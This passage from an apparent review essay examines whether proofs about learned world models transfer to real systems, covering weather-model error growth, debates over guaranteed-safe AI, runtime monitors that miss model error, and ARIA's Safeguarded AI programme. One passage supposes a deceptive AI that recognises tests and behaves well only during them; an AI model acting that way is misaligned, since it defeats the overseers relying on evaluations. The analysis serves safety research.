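The experiment also shows how hard it is to decide which data are "near" a new state. The reduced training set still contained storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these did not help, probably because other physical processes drive them. When Sun and colleagues instead removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the networks learned a good deal from those in other basins. For 3 of the 13 test storms in the western Pacific, a network trained without strong storms from that region did about as well as one trained on all the data. A distance based on pressure or location would have misjudged which storms were useful for training. The dispersion in the nearest-sample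 bound depends on such a distance, and a poorly chosen one makes the Lipschitz constant very large.

FourCastNet is an old model, and Sun and colleagues tested it on only one kind of extreme. They expect newer models that learn in the same way to share the weakness, but the test would have to be repeated on those models to confirm this. Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge that the record-breaking heat they studied is a less severe test of extrapolation, because a local record may resemble weather from elsewhere in the training data. Sun and colleagues established a lower bound on the error for strong storms.

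### How small errors grow

The atmosphere contains both fast, small motions, such as those in a single thundercloud, and slow, large ones. Tiny errors in the small motions grow very quickly and spread to larger scales. The smaller the initial error, the faster it grows, which meteorologists call the butterfly effect. With the exponential growth in the Grönwall bound, each tenfold reduction in error extends the horizon by the same amount, but in the atmosphere each reduction extends it by less than the one before. Even near-perfect measurements therefore can't push the horizon past a certain limit.

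Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that their learned weather models don't reproduce the butterfly effect. Large initial errors grew much as they do in physics-based models, but tiny ones grew far too slowly. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent AI weather models and found that errors spread to larger scales, but the models reproduce the rapid early growth poorly.

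To find the cause, Hassanzadeh and colleagues used Lorenz 96, a simplified system with known equations that couples 8 slow variables to 256 fast ones. In a network trained on all the variables at the shortest time step, small errors grew rapidly, resembling the butterfly effect, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. A network trained only on the slow variables, at a longer time step, forecast them well, but small errors in it grew at about an eighth of the true rate.

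Pangu-Weather shows a similar trade-off. It consists of four networks, which predict 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours ahead in each step. As the step shrinks from 24 hours to one, the growth of small errors becomes more realistic, but the skilful forecast range falls from 9.3 days to 2.0. Part of this loss may arise because the one-hour network takes 24 times as many steps per day as the 24-hour one, which gives its own errors more chances to accumulate.

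Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that leaving out the small scales is a major reason why these models forecast so well. A network can learn the average effect of the small motions without reproducing their rapid error growth, which helps it predict the weather a week ahead.

This is a problem for a proof. If a verifier computed the reachable set of such a model from a very small set of starting states, the set would grow far too slowly, and the real system could soon leave it. The Grönwall derivation allows the network's own Lipschitz constant to be used, but then ε has to include all the effects of the missing fast variables on the slow ones. An experimenter without the equations might instead assume that the real system is no more sensitive than the model. For the slow-variable network, that assumption would understate the growth rate of small errors by a factor of about eight.

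The published growth curves are averages over many starting states. For Lorenz 96, whose equations are known, an experimenter could search for the states where errors grow fastest. Certifying a bound over all 264 variables would be much harder, since the certified mismatches described earlier covered systems with at most seven variables.

### Physical laws in sequence and video models

Known physics can greatly reduce the data that a guarantee needs, so it would help if models that predict well had also learned the underlying law. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests this with a sequence model trained on planetary orbits. The model made accurate predictions even for solar systems it had not seen. The researchers then used a small data set to train it further to predict the force on the planet at each point. If the model had already organised its knowledge around Newton's law,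 a few examples should have been enough for it to predict the force elsewhere.

Researchers searched for a formula that matched the model's force predictions, but the law they obtained made no physical sense.

The test measures what the model infers from a little extra training, so it doesn't show that the original orbit predictions had a large mismatch. The model's one-step errors may be small on any orbit like those in its data. The result does remove a reason for trusting the model elsewhere, for example when another star passes close to the planets. Accurate prediction on familiar orbits is not evidence for the regularity premise that Newton's law would supply. The researchers could have looked for the worst case, because the true law is known and a simple orbit can be specified with only a few numbers.

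Evidence about video models is less precise. *WorldModelBench* (2025) scores generated videos 0 or 1 on each of five physical requirements. Objects should not start moving without a force, deform or change mass irregularly, pass through one another, or float when they should fall, and liquids should flow naturally. The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that current video models capture regularities that usually accompany physical behaviour but do not enforce physical laws. *Aligning Perception, Reasoning, Modeling and Interaction* (2025) similarly finds a clear gap between how fluent the videos look and how consistent their physics is.

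These tests can show that a video model violates a physical law, but they can't provide a value for ε. A ball that floats a centimetre above a table and one that floats a metre above it both score zero. A scene generated from a text prompt also has no real counterpart, so there is no true trajectory to compare it with. Benchmarks that use recordings of real experiments could measure the distance between the generated and real trajectories, but only for those experiments.

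## Arguments over whether model-relative guarantees suffice

Nobody has proved an error bound for a learned model as large as the weather and video models, so the case for guaranteed-safe AI in open-ended settings still rests on argument. Advocates and critics agree that a proof holds only relative to its model, but disagree about how much confidence in the real system it can justify.

### How much the guarantee has to carry

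Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of AI above some threshold of risk or capability to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in its safety. They consider tests inadequate for this because an adversary may find inputs that the testers missed, a deceptive system may recognise a test and behave well during it, and conditions change after the tests end. They therefore rely on the guarantee most where they trust other evidence least, but they don't rely on it alone. They recommend a portfolio of methods with several layers of protection, and they value partial successes such as a reliable remote kill switch.

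Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), who also co-authored the guaranteed-safe AI paper, go further in *Provably safe systems*. They argue that mathematical proof is the only way to guarantee control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at almost any task. In their plan, powerful hardware would run only programs that carry a machine-checkable proof of safety, and DNA synthesisers and drones would not operate without one. They hold that people can precisely model physical, digital and social systems as formal systems, and that even a superintelligent AI cannot do what is provably impossible.

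Tegmark and Omohundro start from Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that only proof can guarantee that AI is safe. Under the theorem, if a statement is true in every possible world that satisfies a set of axioms, it can be proved from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find.

The theorem implies only that a violation occurs in some world that satisfies the axioms, which may not be the actual one. Suppose the axioms for the weight on a spring require friction to be nonnegative but don't specify its value. The claim that the position stays below 0.5 after ten time units then can't be proved, because a spring without friction would violate it. The real spring has enough friction to satisfy the claim, so there is no violation to find. The inference from the lack of a proof to a real violation is valid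 for a computer with finitely many states whose operation the axioms describe completely, because checking every state would amount to a proof.

A proof also doesn't protect a machine that violates its axioms. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have hacked formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties. Tegmark and Omohundro want to counter this threat by extending the proofs to hardware. But they list bounding the error when a computation is used to model a physical system as an open problem. That bound is Premise B, so the only path they see to safe AGI depends on solving this problem.

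### Proofs about models and claims about the world

Critics object that proofs concern symbols, and that nobody can prove anything about the world. Omohundro (2024) invited questions from a mailing list in *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics*, and Jobst Heitzig replied that all models are wrong to some extent, so it is unclear what the guarantee guarantees. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an earlier version of the objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warns that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physical theory next changes.

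Goertzel's worry is the easier one to answer. Dalrymple and colleagues note that current theories seem completely accurate in some domains, and that effects such as quantum gravity appear irrelevant to today's AI. A specification can require the system to stay within those domains. They acknowledge that it is harder to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from the laws of physics alone.

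Defenders reply to Heitzig's question that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts a temperature below 50 degrees may be right even without giving an exact temperature. If the model is a sound over-approximation, meaning that it includes every behaviour of the real system and possibly others, a safety proof in the model also holds for the real system.

The reply is logically correct, but a sound model may be too wide to prove anything. Take a tank of chemicals that starts at 40 degrees and must stay below 50. The reaction releases more heat as it gets hotter, so any departure from 40 degrees grows at a rate of half its size per hour. The true heating rate can also differ from the model's by up to 0.5 degrees per hour. Without that difference, the model would predict 40 degrees forever. A sound model has to include it, and after t hours the temperature can be up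 to

e^(0.5t) − 1

degrees away from 40. After four hours, this is 6.4 degrees and the proof succeeds. After six hours, it is 19.1 degrees, and the set of possible temperatures runs from about 21 to 59.

The designers could try a smaller allowance for error in the heating rate, but no value both lets a six-hour proof succeed and keeps the model sound. The proof requires an allowance of at most 0.26 degrees per hour, and soundness requires at least 0.5. A proof that used 0.26 would be valid for the model, but the model would omit some of what the tank can do. Raising the allowance to 0.5 would make the model sound, but the guarantee would no longer exclude the accident.

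If a cooling system makes departures shrink at the same rate instead, the temperature stays between 39 and 41 degrees indefinitely, and the allowance of 0.5 is harmless. So whether the defenders' reply works depends on the dynamics, as it did for neural ODEs. It also depends on knowing that 0.5 is a true limit, which finite data cannot establish without a regularity assumption. Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition of guaranteed-safe AI doesn't require a sound over-approximation, and their informal one requires it only where feasible.

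The two sides have argued over a more realistic case, DNA screening. Critics say that predicting the harm from a new virus would require simulating a whole human body, with about 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell. Defenders answer that a verifier could screen the virus without predicting the illness. It could compare every protein that the virus encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells, and check whether any pair would let the virus in. If none would, the virus cannot infect anyone. To be sound, the test would also have to reject some useful gene therapies.

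In this case the critics demand more detail than a proof needs. The test still assumes two things about biology, that the calculation never misses a pair that lets the virus in and that a sequence can do harm only by entering a cell this way. The second assumption is too narrow for the specification proposed by Dalrymple and colleagues, which also covers toxic substances.

Over-approximation is hardest when people are part of the environment. A lock is an easy case because its designers can assume nothing about what people type and still prove that the door opens only for the right key. For a chatbot, a set that contains everything a reader might do next includes serious harm, and justifying a narrower set requires a theory of human psychology. Defenders concede that chatbots are a poor fit. To limit manipulation, they suggest asking an AI only for solutions that a verifier can prove to be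 both correct and unique. The AI can then only give the solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit. If 1,024 solutions were acceptable, its choice among them could convey ten bits.

Critics ask how much valuable work has solutions of this kind. They also complain that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the work is feasible, but powerful general AI to argue that it matters. These objections count against the broad claims but not the narrow ones.

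### Monitors that detect model error

Defenders of model-relative guarantees also rely on a runtime monitor, which compares the model's predictions with observations while the system operates and switches to a backup if they disagree. One of their examples is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The hardest thing to simulate was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat, which the engineers approximated with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to compete with human players, although it has no certified error bound. A monitor could detect when real data differ from the approximation.

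A proof establishes that the system is safe if the model is right, and a monitor tests that condition. Critics who support monitors but say a real guarantee would make them pointless therefore go too far. They do have a point, though, because when the model is wrong, the system is only as safe as its monitor and backup.

The monitor has to detect the error and the backup has to take effect before the harm occurs. Suppose the tank's designers assumed an error of 0.26 degrees per hour in the heating rate, but the actual error is a constant 0.5. The monitor raises an alarm when a reading contradicts the model, allowing for a thermometer error of 1 degree. If the thermometer reads 1 degree low, the alarm comes after 3.3 hours, at about 44 degrees. The tank reaches 50 degrees after 4.8 hours, so emergency cooling has an hour and a half to work. If the thermometer may be off by 2.5 degrees, the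 tank can pass 50 before any reading contradicts the model.

Some model errors can be detected only after the system has acted. The table-tennis robot can't detect that its model of the rubber is inaccurate until the ball has left the bat. It loses the point but can improve its next shot. The same delay would be unacceptable for an irreversible decision.

A monitor can also fail by tracking the wrong signal. *When World Models Lie* tests this with a simulated car that enters a slippery area, where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. One existing method trains several prediction networks and makes the car drive cautiously when their predictions differ. The predictions were similar almost everywhere, including in the slippery area, and the car hit an obstacle. The paper's own method measures the gap between predictions and camera images. This gap rose as soon as the car entered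 the area, early enough for the car to steer away.

The paper also proves a guarantee that limits the share of time steps at which the prediction error exceeds the monitor's uncertainty radius. Suppose the target for the online adjustment is 10%, the calibration allows another 5%, and the step size of the adjustment is 0.05. Over 100 steps, the error could then exceed the radius up to 34 times without violating the guarantee. Those 34 steps could include the moments before a collision. In longer runs, the permitted share falls toward 15%.

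The theorem also assumes that the new run is statistically interchangeable with the calibration runs. A slippery area that no calibration run contained would break this assumption. The underlying method doesn't need the assumption if the radius has no upper limit, but the radius can then become infinite. At those steps the monitor treats every state as possible, so the guarantee holds only vacuously.

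### Explicit assumptions and testable ones

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to doubts about world models by arguing that every strategy for safe AI depends on beliefs about the world that could be wrong. A world model makes those beliefs explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. They also argue that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by other means either.

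Explicit assumptions make mismatches easier to diagnose. Prebet and colleagues could find out why their highway simulator broke a proved controller's premises because the specification and the simulator both defined "brake", so anyone could compare the definitions. But a written assumption may still be impossible to confirm. Engineers can test on many surfaces whether a car's brakes can slow it by at least 6 metres per second squared. If the assumption is instead that the Lipschitz constant is at most 2, measurements can refute it but never confirm it.

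A black-box simulator is explicit in an even weaker sense, because its weights are recorded but nobody can tell from them which assumptions about ice they encode. No model contains a record of what its designers forgot. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that accurate prediction alone doesn't make a world model safe. Errors can also enter through observations, memory, the evaluation of plans, the execution of actions and later updates. A complete safety argument needs a premise about each of these, but a bound on ε covers only the dynamics.

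Some assumptions are also riskier than others, which the general point leaves out, and some methods need much weaker ones. The statistical bound from independent tests requires only that the test cases come from the same distribution as the cases in use. A proof over every state requires a bound on the mismatch at every state. The proof offers more if that bound holds, but a user has to weigh this against the chance that it doesn't.

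Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges as a case where theory improved safety. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence for explicit models but weaker evidence for proofs, since, as critics can point out, structural engineers use their models to produce estimates rather than guarantees.

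### From a capable planner to an accurate model

In another reply, Dalrymple and colleagues argue from the danger of AI that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. Many scenarios in which people lose control of AI assume that it can make complicated plans and carry them out reliably, and an AI that can do this must predict the world well.

A theorem by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, gives this argument its best support. They consider an agent that pursues sequences of up to n sub-goals. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They prove that anyone who can question the agent about its choices can recover the probability P of each transition in its environment, with an error of at most

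√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observes which one it pursues. In the version used in *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the agent can aim for a transition to occur exactly r times in n attempts, or exactly r + 1 times. A good agent chooses the likelier count, so the value of r at which its preference switches reveals the transition's probability, P. If P is 0.3 and n is 100, a perfect agent switches at r = 30.

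The result is surprising because it requires no access to the agent's internal workings. But the error bound is weak for rare events. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, it is about 0.07 for a transition with probability one half. For a transition with probability 0.001, it is 0.0047, so the recovered model could give that transition a probability of zero. Reducing the bound for this transition below 0.001 requires sequences of more than 2,200 sub-goals. Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent need not learn such transitions, which is a serious gap when the rare transition is an accident.

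The theorem also assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent observes it completely, and that its rules never change. Twenty-six yes-or-no variables give 67 million states, and the method requires a separate query to the agent for each transition.

Above all, the agent has to be competent at a wide range of goals, whereas a dangerous AI might need to succeed at only one plan. Lu and colleagues examine uneven competence and prove that if an agent does well on goals that isolate a particular transition, its behaviour yields an accurate estimate for that transition. In their example with n = 100, the error bound is 0.67%, compared with 5.31% from the earlier theorem. For transitions where the agent does badly, its behaviour gives no such guarantee, because there is always a false model in which its poor choices look good.

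A simulated maze with 625 positions illustrates this. The agent reached a key and a door by nearly the best route when the task placed them at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when the task used a pen and paper at uncertified ones. Certification also requires checking each result against the true transition probability, or a very good estimate of it. It can therefore confirm that an agent has learned something its examiners already know, but it cannot give an error bound for dynamics that nobody has measured.

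So a planner's success on its chosen path doesn't bound its errors elsewhere. The best case for the reply is that a verifier checking only one proposed plan may not need such a bound, because it needs accurate predictions only for the states that the plan and its possible disturbances can reach. But an AI can carry out its plan while knowing little about the side effects, and a safety specification is largely about side effects. An AI that plans to build a factory has to predict the factory's output correctly, but it can succeed without predicting what happens to the river.

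Planners can also succeed with inaccurate models, as TD-MPC2 did when trained on images. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves that an arbitrarily small model error can reverse a planner's ranking of two actions. It also proves that a model can give the exact value of every policy even if its predicted next states never overlap with the true ones. For example, a model of a machine could get the colour of every indicator light wrong and still predict the machine's output perfectly.

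The argument shows that, if such an AI exists, some of the world is predictable enough for long plans. But the AI's model may not be in a form people can audit, and it may not be accurate where a safety proof relies on it.

### Proofs and models written by AI

Verification has always taken a lot of expert labour, and advocates expect AI to supply it. Proofs suit this approach because a small, trusted program can check them, whoever wrote them. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 300-line checker for the MetaMath system. They compare searching for a proof to searching for a good move in Go, and they expect AI to speed up the search by dividing proofs into parts. A blind search for a proof with 40 binary choices covers about a trillion combinations, but dividing the proof into two independent parts with 20 choices each reduces the total to about two million.

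In 2020, OpenAI's prover solved 56.5% of a set of MetaMath theorems, and in 2022 a prover from Meta reached 82.6%. Automated provers have improved greatly since then. Critics of guaranteed-safe AI generally accept that AI will help with proofs, so it makes sense to assume its advocates have an ideal prover and ask what work would remain.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that no fixed verifier, however much computing power it has, can certify every case that complies with a policy, because some compliant cases are too complex. A missing proof is therefore weaker evidence of a flaw. A verifier that rejects whatever it cannot prove compliant is still safe, but it also rejects some harmless actions.

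An ideal prover would make Premise A much easier to establish and could verify far larger models than existing tools can. It could also help with Premise B where the true equations are known, by proving that a simple model is a sound abstraction of a detailed one. This is the route to a Level 4 world model, and the AI-written proofs would replace some assumptions with theorems.

The prover does not make Premise B any easier to establish for an unknown system. The nearest-sample bound still requires just as many measurements, because the prover can deduce more from existing data but cannot supply the missing data about the system. AI can run experiments, choose informative measurements and suggest structure that would reduce the number needed. Someone then has to justify that structure, since no 300-line program can check whether a premise about the world is true.

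Advocates also want AI to write the world models. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write probabilistic programs that people can read, and identify predictive accuracy as a main challenge. Defenders would keep people in charge of the modelling and use AI to propose changes and find surprising consequences of a draft. This should catch many mistakes, but it works best for those with visibly odd consequences.

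Tegmark and Omohundro note that an AI may need to be at least as capable as AGI before it can convert all its own knowledge into verifiable code, which could be too late. They propose instead that a second AI extract the knowledge from the first one's network. Even perfect extraction would yield only the first AI's model of the world. If that AI's training data contained no examples of ice, the extracted code would be wrong about ice too.

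### Which proposals the evidence reaches

Dalrymple and colleagues describe eight applications, from code translation to stabilising the climate. They also rank specifications by how much safety each would provide. Level 3 covers hand-written rules for limited properties, such as a minimum distance between cars. Level 6 covers hand-written rules for comprehensive properties, and Level 7 would capture everything people want. The evidence from neural ODEs is much more relevant to some of the applications than to others.

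| Setting | Examples | Bearing of the neural ODE evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Code translation, bug-free replacements for old programs | Little, since no learned dynamics are involved |
| Narrow devices | Collision avoidance, a controller for one machine | Direct, with successes and failures |
| Open physical settings | Household robots, medical diagnosis, the climate | The obstacles carry over, the successes mostly don't |
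| Social settings | Chatbots, the economy | Mostly indirect |

For software, the world model consists of assumptions about inputs and attackers. A program's code defines its behaviour, much as the weights define g, and a proof can cover all of that behaviour, but not the hardware or surroundings. Engineers proved that the computer on the Perseverance Mars lander would not fail because of certain errors in its program, but the proof didn't cover the landing. Results about fitted dynamics give no reason to doubt such proofs.

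The evidence is most useful for narrow devices with limited specifications. If the equations are known, or engineers can justify a bound on ε, a proof about a learned model can transfer to the real device. Damping, wide margins, frequent measurements and a reliable backup all help. Some devices don't need a dynamics model to guarantee their main property. For example, a synthesiser that must refuse orders for a fixed list of pathogens can compare each order with the list, although the list may be incomplete.

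Open physical settings have more variables, and the AI may change the conditions under which engineers collected the data. The bump argument still applies, because it holds for any unknown function. The successful proofs are less informative here because they relied on known equations, few degrees of freedom or a region close to the data. The specification is also harder to write. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable stand-in for harm can stop matching real harm once an AI optimises against it, and the oscillator example does not test for that.

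Social settings lack even an agreed list of state variables, so it isn't clear what ε would measure. The neural ODE results neither support nor refute a model that represents people by a set of possible behaviours, but they show that its defenders would have to establish both that the set contains what people will do and that it is narrow enough for the proof to succeed.

The evidence applies most directly to the Level 1 world model, a trained black-box simulator. At Level 2, the Bayesian bound relies on an assumption about the prior instead of the regularity assumption. At Level 3, human experts audit the model, and nobody has measured how reliably an audit finds a missing force or a wrong constant. The neural ODE results apply here only where an audited model contains parts fitted to data. At Level 4, the certified approximations of known equations are encouraging small examples, but they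 don't show whether anyone can derive a useful model of a large system from physics. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes such models as challenging to construct. Level 5 specifications hold in every possible world and involve no fitted model, so evidence about model mismatch doesn't affect them.

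## The record of the UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme on guaranteed-safe AI. It started in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Under the original plan, teams would have used a guarantee in a working physical system. ARIA has since cancelled most of that work, for reasons that have little to do with whether world models can be accurate enough.

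### The original design

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, set out the plan as the programme's first director. Its central idea is a "gatekeeper", an AI that works out what another AI system would do in the real world and keeps it within agreed limits. The plan divided the work into three areas:

- Tooling: a common language for world models, specifications and proofs, with software to store and check them.
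- Machine learning: AI that helps experts write world models, and controllers that a verifier can check against those models.
- Applications: a gatekeeper in real use in a cyber-physical system, meaning one where software interacts with physical processes. Candidates included electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks.

The guarantee would be that the probability of an unsafe outcome stays below a fixed limit for every starting condition in a family of plausible ones. In one of Dalrymple's examples, the AI controller must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. The formula uses the world model to compute both what the controller does and what would have happened without it, so the guarantee is model-relative. A 1% chance that the model is wrong would raise the bound on the real probability of harm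 from 0.01% to about 1.01%.

Dalrymple answers this doubt by saying that teams of people must audit the models before anyone treats them as ground truth. The language is meant to help by expressing uncertainty both as probabilities and as sets of possibilities with no probabilities attached. The disturbance in a neural abstraction, which can take any value up to a bound, is the second kind. ARIA lists 22 theory projects that contribute to the language, seven of them now closed, and wants the result to "soundly over approximate a wide range of application domains". Abate and Giacobbe, who certified neural models of systems with known equations, each lead a project. An engineer can use such a language to state that a disturbance never exceeds 0.03, but somebody still has to find out whether that is true.

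ARIA's April 2025 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI*, gave more detail on the machine-learning work. Under the call, world models should be open to human audit, agree with current science and predict the effects of any relevant intervention. Controllers should come with guarantees over a finite horizon, plus a backup policy that is safe in a wider range of situations but performs the task less well.

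The machine-learning team could have met its main target entirely in simulation by training a controller that had a verified safety bound and outperformed uncertified ones. Evidence about Premise B, that the real system stays close enough to the model, would have had to come from the applications. ARIA planned to narrow these to two to four areas in July 2026, with products or pilot deployments by the end of 2027.

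### The changes and ARIA's reasons for them

ARIA intended to give the whole £18 million machine-learning budget to a single organisation, and set an application deadline of 1 October 2025. On 28 November it announced that it had stopped the selection. In an interview published by ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading AI model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities a dedicated team would have developed would soon arrive anyway, and that ARIA would probably not have chosen any team. ARIA moved the £18 million to tooling and widened the tools' scope to include software and hardware verification.

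In the first half of 2026, ARIA also cancelled the second phase of cyber-physical applications. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, this phase was meant to demonstrate a safer way to offer powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. That mattered most while developers might still decide not to make high-risk AI openly available, a possibility ARIA believes events have ruled out. The first-phase application projects will continue to their scheduled end, and a few may get extensions.

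Dalrymple became an adviser to the programme, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run it from the start, took over as director. Ammann's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), put cybersecurity first, partly because timely international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely. The original plan relied heavily on such an agreement. Dalrymple had argued that competing developers could rationally agree to use superhuman AI only with quantitative guarantees, provided that the work took less than 15 years and yielded more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way. Ammann instead aims to make society more resilient to AI, starting with secure software.

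ARIA doesn't report that any team built a world model and found it too inaccurate, or tried to bound a mismatch and could not, so its account doesn't show that world models failed. The explanations are ARIA's own, and a funding agency has some interest in presenting a cancellation as a response to progress. Dalrymple also said that the programme needed to have an impact sooner and that feedback is much faster in information technology. This implies that physical applications are slower, which critics of guaranteed-safe AI would expect. But slow work can still succeed, and the programme has stopped most of the physical work before anyone could tell whether it would.

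### What the application projects produced

ARIA features one application project on its web page, SAILS, which works on pharmaceutical supply chains. The chief executive and chief technology officer of HASH, a start-up, lead the project. The team interviewed more than 80 people who work in these supply chains, built a library of mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and identified the most promising uses for Safeguarded AI. It is now working with industrial partners to build and test products.

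ARIA's summary mentions no safety guarantee for any of these models and no bound on how far a model can differ from a real supply chain. The project's own publications may contain such results, but the summary is only evidence that there is demand for the models, not that they are accurate.

A simple example shows what a bound would have to cover. Suppose a hospital orders a drug once a month, when it has 14 days' supply left, and the model assumes that delivery takes at most 12 days. In the model, the hospital provably never runs out. Because of the two-day margin, the result also holds for the real hospital if no delivery takes more than 14 days. Suppose also that all 300 recorded deliveries took at most 14 days. If deliveries are independent and conditions stay the same, we can be 95% confident that each future delivery has at most about a 1% chance of taking longer. Over ten years, or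 120 orders, that guarantees only about a 30% chance of never running out.

The true chance may be much higher. To establish the true chance, the team would need far more records or a reason why long delays cannot happen, such as a second supplier close by. Even then, a factory closure could affect every delivery at once, and the team could learn little about that risk from records of normal years.

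### How the revised thesis treats the gap

Ammann is careful about what a proof would cover, describing planning tools whose recommendations come with "checkable guarantees relative to a formal model". For automated systems, she proposes certifying a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller together. Safety would depend on an accurate model of the recovery manoeuvre, as in the design that Mehmood and colleagues tested.

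The monitor would alert people to anomalies. Ammann presents it as an extra layer of defence, so the thesis doesn't rely on monitoring to make an inaccurate model safe.

She expects AI to write most of the proofs. People would then have to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them. ARIA is therefore funding tools that help auditors find edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. This directs human effort to work that a proof checker cannot help with. An auditor might well notice that the hospital's model leaves out factory closures. But however good the tools are, an auditor cannot tell from the model alone whether 12 days is really the longest delivery time. That takes data and an argument that the data cover the cases that matter.

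A proof can also be attached to the wrong system. Ammann notes that a regulator who receives somebody else's proof needs good reason to believe it concerns the system in question. The proof for the bouncing-ball model whose file somebody renamed "car" would not meet this requirement.

For scientific models, such as those of epidemics, the climate or the economy, Ammann suggests that verifiers may have to check consistency instead of correctness, because the evidence is mixed and the causes are uncertain. In a model of an epidemic in a town of 1,000 people, each susceptible, infected or recovered, a verifier could prove that the three groups always add up to 1,000 and that none ever falls below zero. This would catch real mistakes, especially when researchers join several models together. But the same proof holds whether each infected person infects two others or four, and a hospital that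 plans for two may run out of beds if the true number is four. Consistency is a reasonable goal for science, but it provides no transferred guarantee.

The thesis sets no target for how closely any model should match its real system. Ammann still wants to extend the tools to energy, transport and medical devices as they mature. She does not yet know how fast this can happen, and has not decided whether to open another call for applications in 2027, the programme's last year.

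### Why software is the easier case

The first cybersecurity call closed on 1 July 2026, and by October ARIA was funding eight projects. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. ARIA's page describes the projects' aims, and it is too early to judge the projects by results. ARIA expects to support three to six more teams through a further call, worth £20 million according to its *Funding opportunities*. These teams must prove key security properties "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions", and a separate team will then attack each verified system.

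People can verify a program without discovering the laws it obeys, because people wrote those laws. A processor's manual defines what every instruction does, and the manufacturer designs the chip to match. If an instruction adds 1 to an eight-bit number, the manual specifies the result for all 256 values, including 255, which wraps around to 0. The rule isn't inferred from data, so it can't miss a deviation between data points.

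Digital hardware also prevents small errors from growing. If a circuit represents 0 by zero volts and 1 by one volt, a signal that has drifted to 0.9 volts still counts as a 1, and the next component restores it to nearly one volt. This has the same effect as contraction. Small disturbances disappear within a step, so a real chip can follow its mathematical model exactly for billions of steps, whereas a learned model of a weight on a spring is always slightly wrong.

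Recent results show how far proofs can go under these conditions. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a news report on the work, Claude turned existing random tests into formal specifications and wrote the proofs, which a separate program checked. One bug it found in an image decoder required an input of about 64 megabytes. Nobody can test every input of that size, but a proof has to cover every input the specification allows, so trying to write one can expose a bug that years of testing missed.

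Google DeepMind has verified the code of Signal, the protocol that encrypts messages in several popular apps. According to the news outlet ETV Bharat (2026), people and AI models wrote the specifications together, human experts reviewed each one, and AI agents produced more than six million lines of proof. The process took four weeks. The proofs cover both the protocol's design and the code that runs on the device, which matters because a design is a model of the code, and weaknesses often lie in the gap between them. The researchers could close this gap with a theorem because the design and the code were both formal objects, as were the neural networks and known equations that Mathiesen and colleagues compared.

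At least for writing proofs, these results support Dalrymple's prediction that general progress in AI would supply much of what the cancelled team was meant to build. They are much weaker evidence about world models, since neither project required learning how a physical system behaves.

Software proofs also depend on assumptions about the world. RBC-Ukraine reports that Claude's proofs apply only to single-threaded programs for one family of processors, in a modelled Linux environment. If real Linux behaves differently from the model, the proofs may not apply. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel that keeps applications isolated from one another. In August 2026, Proofcraft (2026) completed a proof that seL4 enforces this isolation on a common type of 64-bit Arm processor. The proof holds only under a published list of assumptions, and work on verifying how the system starts up has just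 begun.

There is good evidence that such assumptions can hold in practice. Ammann writes that in an earlier American military research programme, verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, among them a manned helicopter. However, the specification remains a weak point. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that people must first define how an application should behave, and that designers cannot anticipate everything that happens once the public starts using it.

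The helicopter also shows the limits of software proofs for cyber-physical systems. A proof of isolation can show that an attacker who takes over one application cannot tamper with the flight controls, but checking whether those controls use an accurate model of how the helicopter responds to a gust of wind requires measurements of the helicopter.
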